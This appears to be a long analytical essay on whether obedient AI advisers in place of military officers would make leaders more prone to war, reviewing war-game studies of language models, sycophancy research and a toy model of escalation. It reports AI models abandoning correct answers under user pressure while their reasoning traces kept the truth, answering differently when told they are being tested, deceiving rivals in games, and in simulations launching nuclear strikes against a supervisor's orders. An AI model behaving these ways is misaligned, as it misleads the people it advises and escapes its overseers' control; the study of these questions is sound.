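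Saunders similarly concludes from her cases that elites are more likely to prevent a war when the leader already leans against it, or when success looks unlikely or very uncertain. In 2013 Obama was ambivalent about bombing Syria for using chemical weapons, and advice from General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was one of several things holding him back. In a public letter to the Senate that July, Dempsey set out the costs and risks of intervening. In August the British parliament voted against joining an attack. Obama asked Congress for approval, which it showed little sign of giving, and then accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons.

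Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, Dempsey's predecessor, had also doubted that the United States should intervene in Libya in 2011, but Obama joined the air campaign. Britain and France were eager to act. Obama had ruled out ground troops, so few Americans were likely to die, and a general's warnings about casualties carry less weight in such a war.

Military advice is therefore a moderate restraint on optional wars that would need many ground troops, provided the president already has doubts. It restrains air campaigns less, and has even less effect on a president who is determined to fight, as Bush was over Iraq. When officers see a direct threat, they may not restrain the president at all. Burrows complains that Saunders mostly ignores the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy had to resist both his generals and Dean Acheson. Taylor recalled that Kennedy had been greatly impressed by *The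 Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began.

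## How do AI systems behave as military advisers?

Current AI systems give inconsistent advice about war. In hypothetical crises, large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) recommend force more or less often depending on the model, the country it advises and the wording of the question. They often give different answers to the same question, and many give in when a user keeps disagreeing. Few experiments have compared them with people, so it is unclear whether they recommend force more or less often than officers would.

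### Planning support and advice on whether to fight

The American armed forces already use AI for a good deal of staff work. One tool, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. In the war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Other systems route forces, allocate supplies and draft courses of action. Since December 2025 Pentagon staff have also had access to commercial chatbots through the GenAI.mil platform, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents that help with planning. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic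 and International Studies in Washington, tested whole staffs of AI agents.

Most of this work is planning support, which helps a commander fight a war that somebody else has decided on. For example, a target list helps him choose which radar sites to hit first once the decision to bomb the country has been made. Planning support is harder to separate from advice on whether to use force when a system drafts courses of action. If every draft involves bombing, the president may never consider a blockade.

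US policy is to use obedient AI systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI that President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in use should be "robust, steerable, controllable". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must also end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A system could meet all these requirements and still give its commander a bad estimate.

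### Models as leaders

Research on language models in military crises began in 2024 with two experiments, one led by Juan-Pablo Rivera and the other by Max Lamparth. Both raised concerns about escalation. Many later experiments, like Rivera's, have asked models to act as decision-makers rather than advisers.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides chose at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the model that had made the choice was told.

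At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table shows the share of games in which each model went beyond threats and displays.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program escalated a lesser choice to all-out war as an accident, though the lesser choices were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

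GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not fully explain the change.

The models also deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once a game turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Misleading an enemy is sometimes part of a leader's job, so this is poor evidence about whether a model would mislead the leader it works for.

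No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games may be partly responsible. Each game had a winner and a loser, whereas in Fearon's example of dividing $100 both sides do better by settling. A player trying to win a contest has much less reason to concede than a president trying to avoid a war.

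In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to act as a leader and rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. He varied seven facts of the crisis across five scenarios, which made 640 versions, and ran each version 100 times. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10 points, and heavy casualties or economic damage generally lowered it by 5 to 10.

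Giving so much weight to public support is reasonable for an elected leader but less so for an adviser. Lin-Greenberg also raised this problem with officers.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Telling a model that it is being tested for alignment can make it much less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) put 20 newer models in the position of a leader considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each model rated its willingness from 0 to 100 under 32 combinations of facts, ten times each. It then repeated the ratings with this sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's own average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 27 to almost zero.

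The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. Chupilkin finds little evidence that the models became more concerned about civilians. After he adjusted for the narrower range of scores, civilian casualties had about the same effect as before, while the chance of success, public support, military casualties and economic cost all had less, and an officer might not consider the reduced weight on military casualties an improvement.

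The change in scores has at least two possible explanations. The models may behave more cautiously when they are under observation, much as Feaver's officers work when they expect the president to find out if they shirk. Or they may treat the sentence as a hint about the answer the user wants. Chupilkin does not claim to have found deception, and his design cannot show which words had the effect. A researcher could separate the explanations by telling the models that they are being tested for military effectiveness. If their scores then rose, they would be following the hint. Either way, a government that announces a safety test may learn little about what the system will recommend in ordinary use.

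### Models as advisers

Two studies from August 2026 more closely resemble an adviser's work. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

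In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. The share that recommended using nuclear weapons was below 2 percent for every model and zero for Claude.

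Claude's record here looks very different from its record in Payne's games, where an earlier version used tactical nuclear weapons 86 percent of the time. A model has many more opportunities to use them in a game, which lasts about 16 turns on average. A model with a 10 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about four games out of five. But the number of turns cannot explain the whole difference, because a model that never recommends nuclear use would not use nuclear weapons however long the game lasted. The change of version may have mattered. The task may have mattered too, because in Payne's games Claude was the leader, faced a rival that was also escalating, and was playing to win.

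The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of questions and Gemini on 13 percent. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

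This inconsistency lets users repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five. A staff officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and he can show his superiors only that answer. A staff could prevent this by asking many times and reporting every answer.

The models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had less effect than changing the country. It raised the rate of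 nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no clear change.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A general label such as "hawk" or "dove" is therefore as misleading for a model as for an officer.

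A model's advice can depend more on the language of the question than on its content. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country that had nuclear weapons and faced a rival that had none. The models had to choose a level of pressure for the last round of a contest over a resource. The highest level was a nuclear launch, which guaranteed victory, and the rival could not retaliate. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how well the country was doing and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models chose to launch, first in English and then in Japanese.

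| Model | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

Claude was much less likely to launch in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in both languages. Other languages had no consistent effect. French reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when its side was already winning, but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent.

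Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning was responsible, using Claude Sonnet in the scenario where its side was already winning. When the question was in English, the model launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. The reasoning language had the larger effect. But telling the model to write out its analysis in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, and a staff officer might add an instruction like that without considering its effect.

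It is unclear which of these models was more obedient. The leaders had asked to win, and a launch made victory certain. A model that held back in a losing position was disregarding its instructions, unless it had correctly guessed that the leaders would not want to win that way. Feaver's test, what a fully informed civilian would want, is hard to apply because the instructions left out most of what such a civilian would want to know. When Claude Sonnet held back in the English runs, its reasoning usually included moral terms absent from the instructions. It launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included such terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

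### Comparisons with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students who had taken part in four simulations at American universities, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students had represented a country or an organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round. The models received the same briefings and options.

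In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The models therefore predicted the students' second-round choices little or no better than chance.

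This does not show that the models chose badly. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and without one there is no way to tell how much agreement to expect. The students were also not officers or officials. Like the students' choices, the models' choices became more severe from the first round to the second, and Gemini's and Claude's did so most sharply. Yet all the models explained their choices mainly in the language of stability and cooperation, so a president who reads only the explanation could miss how forceful the recommendation is.

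### What invented crises can and cannot show

These experiments are most convincing when they change only one detail. If a model recommends a nuclear threat for North Korea but not for the United States in the same situation, the difference must come from the country or from random variation between runs. If the model changes its answer when asked the same question again, it is inconsistent, whatever the right answer was. These findings don't depend on whether the crisis is realistic.

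The rates are a much weaker guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis. They depend heavily on the task, as Claude's two very different records suggest. They also depend on what the task leaves out. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not ask for more information, consult allies or attach conditions, as a competent staff would want to. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine or add conditions to the listed options. A model may also recognise that a crisis is fictional. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear launch.

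There is also no agreed standard for a good answer. A model that recommends force in 20 percent of crises might be reckless or timid, depending on the crises. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, partly because experts disagree so much, so their benchmark can rank models but cannot show whether replacing a general with a model would make the advice more or less warlike.

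A single answer also leaves out the president, who can argue with her adviser, ask for a different option or ignore the recommendation. Military systems will have their own instructions and access to secret documents, and may behave differently from the public versions. Developers replace models every few months, so findings about a particular version soon go out of date.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It directly affects how candid a model can be as an adviser, because an adviser who gives way to the president cannot warn her.

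Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven models changed their answers after a single line of disagreement. They replayed each conversation with and without that line, for about 760,000 replays in all. Many of the questions asked whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly. When the user said fairly confidently that the opposite answer was right, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without the line, while Claude Opus 5's rate did not change.

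How far the models moved depended heavily on how the user disagreed. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, GPT-5 mini moved by less than 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 22 points when questioned this way, but by only 13 when the user stated an opinion. Across the models, how far a model moved in response to an opinion was almost unrelated to how far it moved when questioned. A president who asks an AI adviser "are you sure?" therefore learns little about whether it would keep its answer if she stated her opinion. She would do better to get its estimate before giving her own.

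A stated opinion swayed models most on questions that were difficult for them. The effect was about 40 points larger when a model's own answers were already divided than when they all agreed. Claude Sonnet 5's answers moved by 25 points on average, but by 92 on the ten questions where they were most divided. Decisions about war are probably more like those ten, since the models in the nuclear benchmark gave divided answers to most escalation questions even without any pressure.

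A president may also argue with her advisers for much longer than one line. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a mistaken user who invented a new argument on every turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question based on a factual error, and half with one based on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's mistake as true.

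| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include between 2 and 8 percent of cases in which the model had not given the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, but a person who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

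In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they reply, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left out the correction. Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which models gave in. Among the models whose traces they could read, the correct position still appeared in the trace for 50 to 89 percent of these replies.

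When a general tells a president that an operation will succeed, she cannot see whether he believes it. If an AI gave the same advice, her staff could sometimes find doubts in its reasoning traces that it left out of its reply. But in many cases the traces would contain no such doubts, and earlier research that Chupilkin cites shows that a model's explanation can omit what really changed its answer.

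Sycophancy in military systems may be less severe than these results suggest. The simulated user never tired and never accepted a good argument. The models had only minimal instructions, whereas a military system could be instructed to keep its estimate unless the user supplies new evidence, which Tang and colleagues did not test. War also differs from traffic lights in that the user may know something the model doesn't, and a president with better intelligence would want her adviser to change its mind. Huang and Zhang found that on arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without reworking the problem. A count of changed answers would treat both as equally sycophantic.

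### Do officers defer to machine advice?

Bad advice from a machine does harm only if people follow it. Researchers call excessive trust in a machine *automation bias* and the rejection of good machine advice *algorithm aversion*. In an example of algorithm aversion, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

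Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each participant used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most cases, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

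The cadets were less easily misled than the civilians. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. Among trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

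Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 516 trials for cadets, which is almost exactly the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets did five easy trials each, and about 44 percent of those trials had AI advice, which makes 519). If they counted all of those trials, many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had kept an answer that the AI confirmed.

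The study's results are encouraging, but only for a narrow task in which cadets can check the shape of a wing against a guide. A president has no similar way to check an estimate that she has a 70 percent chance of winning a war. The cadets were also about 23 years old and had taken courses on AI, which many generals and cabinet members have not done. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots became common, so some of the difference between the two groups may be due to timing.

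People may also come to trust a system on tasks where it has no record because it has done well on others. Kahn and colleagues review earlier research which found that people over-rely on a consistently accurate machine more often than on one whose accuracy varies. After years of correct target identifications and supply forecasts, a military staff might accept the system's prediction about whether the country would win a war without questioning it.

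A president may not know that she is relying on a machine. If a staff officer asks an AI system for a casualty estimate and a general presents it as his own, she will give it the weight she gives to a general's judgment. Her civilian advisers will be no better able to question it. If she asks the general to explain the estimate, he may be unable to, which would give her some reason to doubt it.

### How obedient are present systems?

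Current AI systems are not reliably obedient, and they can disobey either by refusing to help with the use of force or by using force against orders. The models that refused to answer Touchent's direct questions about a nuclear launch withheld advice that their user had asked for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations that Xu and colleagues ran in 2025 with twelve models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. By contrast, in the cases that Tier counted, American officers shirked only to avoid using force.

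## Would obedient AI in place of officers make leaders more or less prone to war?

Obedient AI would probably make a leader more willing to start wars if it replaced cautious officers, and less willing if it replaced officers who press for force. The effect would also depend on which of the officers' jobs it took over and whether its advice was honest. No government has tried this, so the answer is an inference from evidence about officers, language models and bargaining between states.

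### What scholars have argued

Most research on military AI is about weapons and targets, but some is about how AI might affect the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce 13 articles on this subject and describe two ways AI could affect that decision. In *automated self-defence*, a machine detects an apparent attack and responds without waiting for a person. In *decision support*, it makes predictions or recommendations and people still decide. Erskine and Miller expect existing technology to do more of this work, though they acknowledge they are speculating.

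Erskine and Miller worry about the loss of human caution. States judge how likely a rival is to fight by assuming that people with fears and second thoughts will decide, and AI may make that assumption false. Erskine and Miller are writing about human judgement in general, so applying their point to reluctant generals, whose second thoughts a president can't remove, is an inference.

Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, comes closest to saying that war would become easier to start. She warns of "a new era of opportunistic warfare", but also thinks AI might help to prevent conflict. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis suggest a slower danger, arguing that a state which builds AI into all its deliberations may become worse at learning from its mistakes, and so less responsive when other countries condemn its wars.

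Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful. In a brief in Erskine's (2025) collection of policy recommendations, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, they argue that AI could help a leader see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that her own moves may have caused that fear. They apply the idea to the Cuban missile crisis and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. These are thought experiments, so they can show that such advice would have been useful, but not that an AI system would have given it.

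All these arguments compare AI with human judgement. Whether replacing officers would lead to more war also depends on how the officers influenced the leader's decisions.

### An invented model

Suppose a leader faces a series of crises, and her net gain from fighting in each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Officers who oppose a war do her political harm, *c*, through leaks, testimony or a refusal to endorse it, and she fights if her gain exceeds *c*. The chance of war in each crisis is then (1 − *c*)/2.

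Once a war has begun, her gain from escalating is a second draw between −1 and 1, independent of the first. Officers who want more force add a push *p*, and she escalates if her gain plus *p* is more than zero. The chance that she escalates is therefore (1 + *p*)/2. In the table, every cost and push is 0.2 in size, and neutral AI adds nothing at either stage. All these numbers are invented.

| Who influences the leader | Crises that become wars | Wars that escalate | Crises that end in escalated war |
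|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who oppose starting wars but want more force later | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Officers who favour force at both stages | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Neutral AI at both stages | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Neutral AI before the war, officers who want more force during it | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Officers who oppose starting wars, then neutral AI during the war | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| AI that flatters a leader inclined to fight | 60% | 60% | 36% |
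| AI that flatters a leader inclined towards peace | 40% | 40% | 16% |

The officers in the top row behave as American officers are supposed to. If neutral AI replaces them, the leader starts ten more wars per hundred crises, but nine of the ten stay limited. If neutral AI replaces officers who favour force throughout, she starts fewer wars and far fewer of them escalate.

Partial replacement can be worse than either keeping the officers or replacing them all. A president who asks an AI whether to fight, but leaves the conduct of the war to generals who want more force, ends up in escalated war in 30 percent of crises. If she instead listens to cautious officers beforehand and to neutral AI once the war is under way, the figure falls to 20 percent. A government could easily end up with partial replacement by adopting AI advice in the capital years before it changed who commands in the field.

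The near tie between 24 and 25 percent depends on the values chosen for this example. Neutral AI leads to more escalated wars than these officers do only if (1 − *c*)(1 + *p*) is less than 1. With a cost of 0.2, this means the officers' push must be below 0.25. If the push were slightly stronger, above 0.25, neutral AI would reduce the number of escalated wars while still increasing the total number of wars.

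The result also depends on treating the two draws as independent. A leader who has a lot to gain from starting a war probably has a lot to gain from escalating it too. In the extreme case, a single draw determines both decisions. Any leader keen enough to start a war is then keen enough to escalate it, whoever advises her, and neutral AI raises escalated wars from 40 percent of crises to 50. Real leaders are presumably somewhere between this case and full independence. If officers of the American type are as cautious about starting wars as the model assumes, replacing them would therefore probably mean somewhat more large wars as well as more small ones.

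Tier's record of American decisions gives a rough check on the ten-point difference. Officers who opposed force prevailed over civilians who wanted it in four of his 44 cases, or 9 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because President Bush, for example, had his own doubts about Bosnia in 1992. It could also be larger, because when officers quietly talked a president out of a war, Tier's method counts the president as agreeing with them.

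### If AI gives the advice

An AI adviser that obeys the president will not criticise her to the press or resign. Resignations can inform the public as well as embarrass a leader. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's plan for automated missile defence. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he then published his technical objections, including that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. An obedient system might have raised the same objections, but only with the officials who ran the project.

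A leader with obedient AI in place of officers also has no general to win over, and none whose opposition to the mission could lose her public support. But she would give up the smaller gain in support that a general's endorsement brings, and retired officers could still criticise her on television. Voters might even take it as a warning if no officer would speak for a war, though nobody has tested how they would react.

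Generals also make restraint politically risky. With an obedient adviser, President Obama could have chosen the narrow campaign he leaned towards in Afghanistan in 2009 without risking the Pentagon's support. Removing the generals' political weight frees dovish presidents from pressure to fight and hawkish ones from pressure to hold back, so the effect on the number of wars depends on who holds office and what the generals prefer.

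An AI adviser has no budget or promotion to protect. If Van Evera is right that armed forces exaggerate foreign threats to justify their size, replacing officers with AI would remove a source of false alarms. But the companies that build the systems have their own interests. Erskine and Miller argue that American technology firms talk up a race with China partly because it helps them commercially, such as by helping them resist regulation. An AI system could also learn an army's habits of thought from its documents. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Risa Brooks points out that machine advice reflects the human-generated data behind it. A system trained on decades of threat assessments might exaggerate threats even though it has nothing to gain from doing so.

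A president might take an AI's warning more seriously than a general's because the AI has nothing to gain. If she discounts the general's estimate because she suspects him of exaggerating, but gives the AI's as much weight as her own, the AI's warning could stop an attack that the same warning from him would not. A candid AI with no power over her could therefore restrain her more than a general she distrusts. This is an inference from how advice works in general, and it assumes that she would not suspect the AI of some other bias, such as excessive caution built in by its makers.

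AI might also be less prone to wartime optimism. A commander who reports that his offensive is working is defending his record, and an AI has no record to defend unless someone gives it one. But if human commanders still write the reports that the AI reads, their optimism will reach the president anyway, and it will seem neutral because it comes from a machine. President Kennedy doubted what the military told him about Vietnam, and he could at least compare it with newspaper reports.

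Even if an AI adviser gives an honest estimate, the estimate may be poor. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI does well where data are plentiful and tasks repeat, while wars are rare, confusing and unlike one another. Neil Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) examines the principle in just war theory that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success. As Erskine and Miller summarise him, leaders who rely on AI advice fail to develop a "tragic sensibility" and the wisdom to ask the right questions. A president may trust a figure of 62 percent more than a general's uneasy "probably" because the figure looks calculated. Karina Vold, another contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, replies in effect that human commanders get tired and emotional and may overlook good options.

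### If AI does the planning

An AI planning staff would draw up the blockade that human planners left off the list, but having more options would not necessarily lead to less war. Suppose that in ten crises a president who can choose only between invasion and diplomacy invades twice. If she can also choose a blockade, she uses it in place of one invasion and in three crises where she would otherwise have negotiated. She then uses force five times instead of twice, though only one of the five is an invasion. If more than one in four blockades turned into a major war, she would have more major wars than before.

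That arithmetic counts against the idea that a narrow set of options always pushes leaders towards war. American officers who offered "all or nothing" often hoped the president would choose nothing, and they could not present the choice that way if a staff could always produce a workable small operation. The counterargument is that the president is entitled to the small operation, and that it will sometimes replace a large one.

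An honest planning system would also make wars easier to start if officers more often overstate the troops that a mission needs, and harder if they more often understate what a popular war would take. In every case that Tier judged to be shirking, officers were trying to avoid force, which suggests that honest planning would on balance make it easier for the United States to start wars.

Planning estimates also rest on assumptions, and an obedient system will use the ones it is given. If a machine had produced General Shinseki's high estimate of the troops needed to occupy Iraq, a deputy defence secretary who disagreed could have told it to assume that Iraqis would welcome the troops, and it would have produced a smaller figure. The system would have followed its instructions without stating anything false, as long as the assumption appeared somewhere in the report. A human staff can accept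 such an instruction too, but a senior planner may say that he does not believe the assumption.

An AI planning staff would also speed up decisions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that AI can "compress opportunities for political intervention". She presents this mainly as an advantage over an enemy, but it can also rush the leader who has the system. If a complete plan for an air strike had been ready on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy might have ordered the attack before he and his advisers had time to reconsider.

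Fast planning can also give a president more time. Human staffs want an early decision because they need weeks to plan. If planning took hours, she could negotiate for longer without losing the option to fight. She might not use the extra time, though, and moving ships and troops would still be slow.

Complete replacement may also be least realistic for the planning staff. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* criticises the assumption that AI simply substitutes for people, because new technology usually creates new work. Somebody has to supply the data, connect the systems and repair them. Dennis Müller and colleagues, in Erskine and Miller's collection, call the people who link developers with users "integrators" and consider them important and neglected. These people could leak information, delay work or quietly change a setting, as officers do now. A president who replaced her planners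 might have new people to monitor, whose work she understood even less.

### If AI carries out the orders

A leader whose forces obey her at once no longer has to worry that fleets will move slowly or that her orders will go unenforced. For example, obedient machines would have followed Reagan's 1983 order to loosen the rules on using force in Lebanon, and the United States might have become more deeply involved in the civil war there. But delay can also prolong fighting, because an order to cease fire or withdraw can arrive late, and an officer who disagrees with it can find reasons to fight on.

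The larger change would be that wars put fewer American soldiers at risk. Brooks notes that robots may allow much smaller forces to do what now takes major deployments. If no Americans would die in a mission, the limits on American deaths that officers and civilians gave in the Triangle Institute survey would be irrelevant, and the most common military objection to optional wars would be much weaker. This is probably the clearest reason to expect more wars, and it applies whether or not the machines are obedient, as long as they replace soldiers.

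Two things weaken the argument that leaders would use force more readily if machines replaced soldiers. Feaver and Gelpi found that the public fears defeat more than deaths, and a force of machines can still be defeated. Losing a machine also creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American aircraft, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Uncrewed forces might therefore lead to more small uses of force but less escalation, which would be better than the model's rate of one escalated war for every two begun.

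Machines can also start a war that no leader chose. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes three imaginary cases in which autonomous systems do so by mistake. In one the system is flawed, in another an enemy has corrupted its data, and in a third it is competing with a rival's machine. Erskine and Miller recount that one scenario involves underwater vehicles that cannot interpret a warning shot. A human captain can make the same mistake, like the one who fired on a patrol boat in the invented island crisis. But Deeks thinks a rival may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so a machine's mistake could be more dangerous than a human's of the same size. These accidental wars would add to any the leader wants, but they don't make her more inclined to fight.

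Replacing soldiers with obedient AI would also protect dictators from military coups. In Kim's figures, countries where one civilian rules alone start the most disputes, and an obedient AI army would let more rulers govern that way. But dictators who no longer feared a coup might find it safer to make concessions to a foreign rival, if Debs and Goemans are right that fear of losing power makes them refuse. We can only guess which effect would be larger, though there is more evidence for the first.

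### Obedience without candour

An AI can obey every order and still give bad advice. Current AI systems often give way when a user disagrees, so this is a practical problem. In the invented model, an AI that flatters a leader inclined to fight adds 0.2 to what she expects to gain at each stage. The result is 36 percent, the same as with officers who favour force throughout, although the AI has no preference for war. If it flatters a leader who hopes to avoid war, the figure is 16 percent, the lowest in the table. A flattering adviser therefore makes policy depend more on what the leader already wanted.

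Flattery on both sides is worse than flattery on one. In Fearon's example of dividing $100, a deal is possible as long as the two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 percent. If the odds are even and both advisers are candid, the estimates add up to 100 and many deals are possible. If one AI adds 20 points to please its leader, the total is 120 and a deal is still possible. If both AIs do this, the total is 140 and the only deal both leaders would accept is an equal split. With any more flattery, under any deal, at least one leader would prefer war.

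A candid AI adviser would prevent some wars that a leader would start by mistake, but not those that benefit her at her country's expense. If a war would do the country more harm than good, the AI would tell her so. A leader with a strong political bias, in Jackson and Morelli's sense, would believe the report and attack anyway. Cautious generals could have made the war damaging to her personally, which an accurate report does not do.

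An obedient AI owes its honest estimate to the leader, while American generals also have to answer questions from Congress. A president could learn from her AI that an attack would probably fail, tell it to write the best possible case for attacking, and send only that case to Congress. The AI would have been candid with her and obedient throughout, but legislators would know less than if they had questioned a reluctant general.

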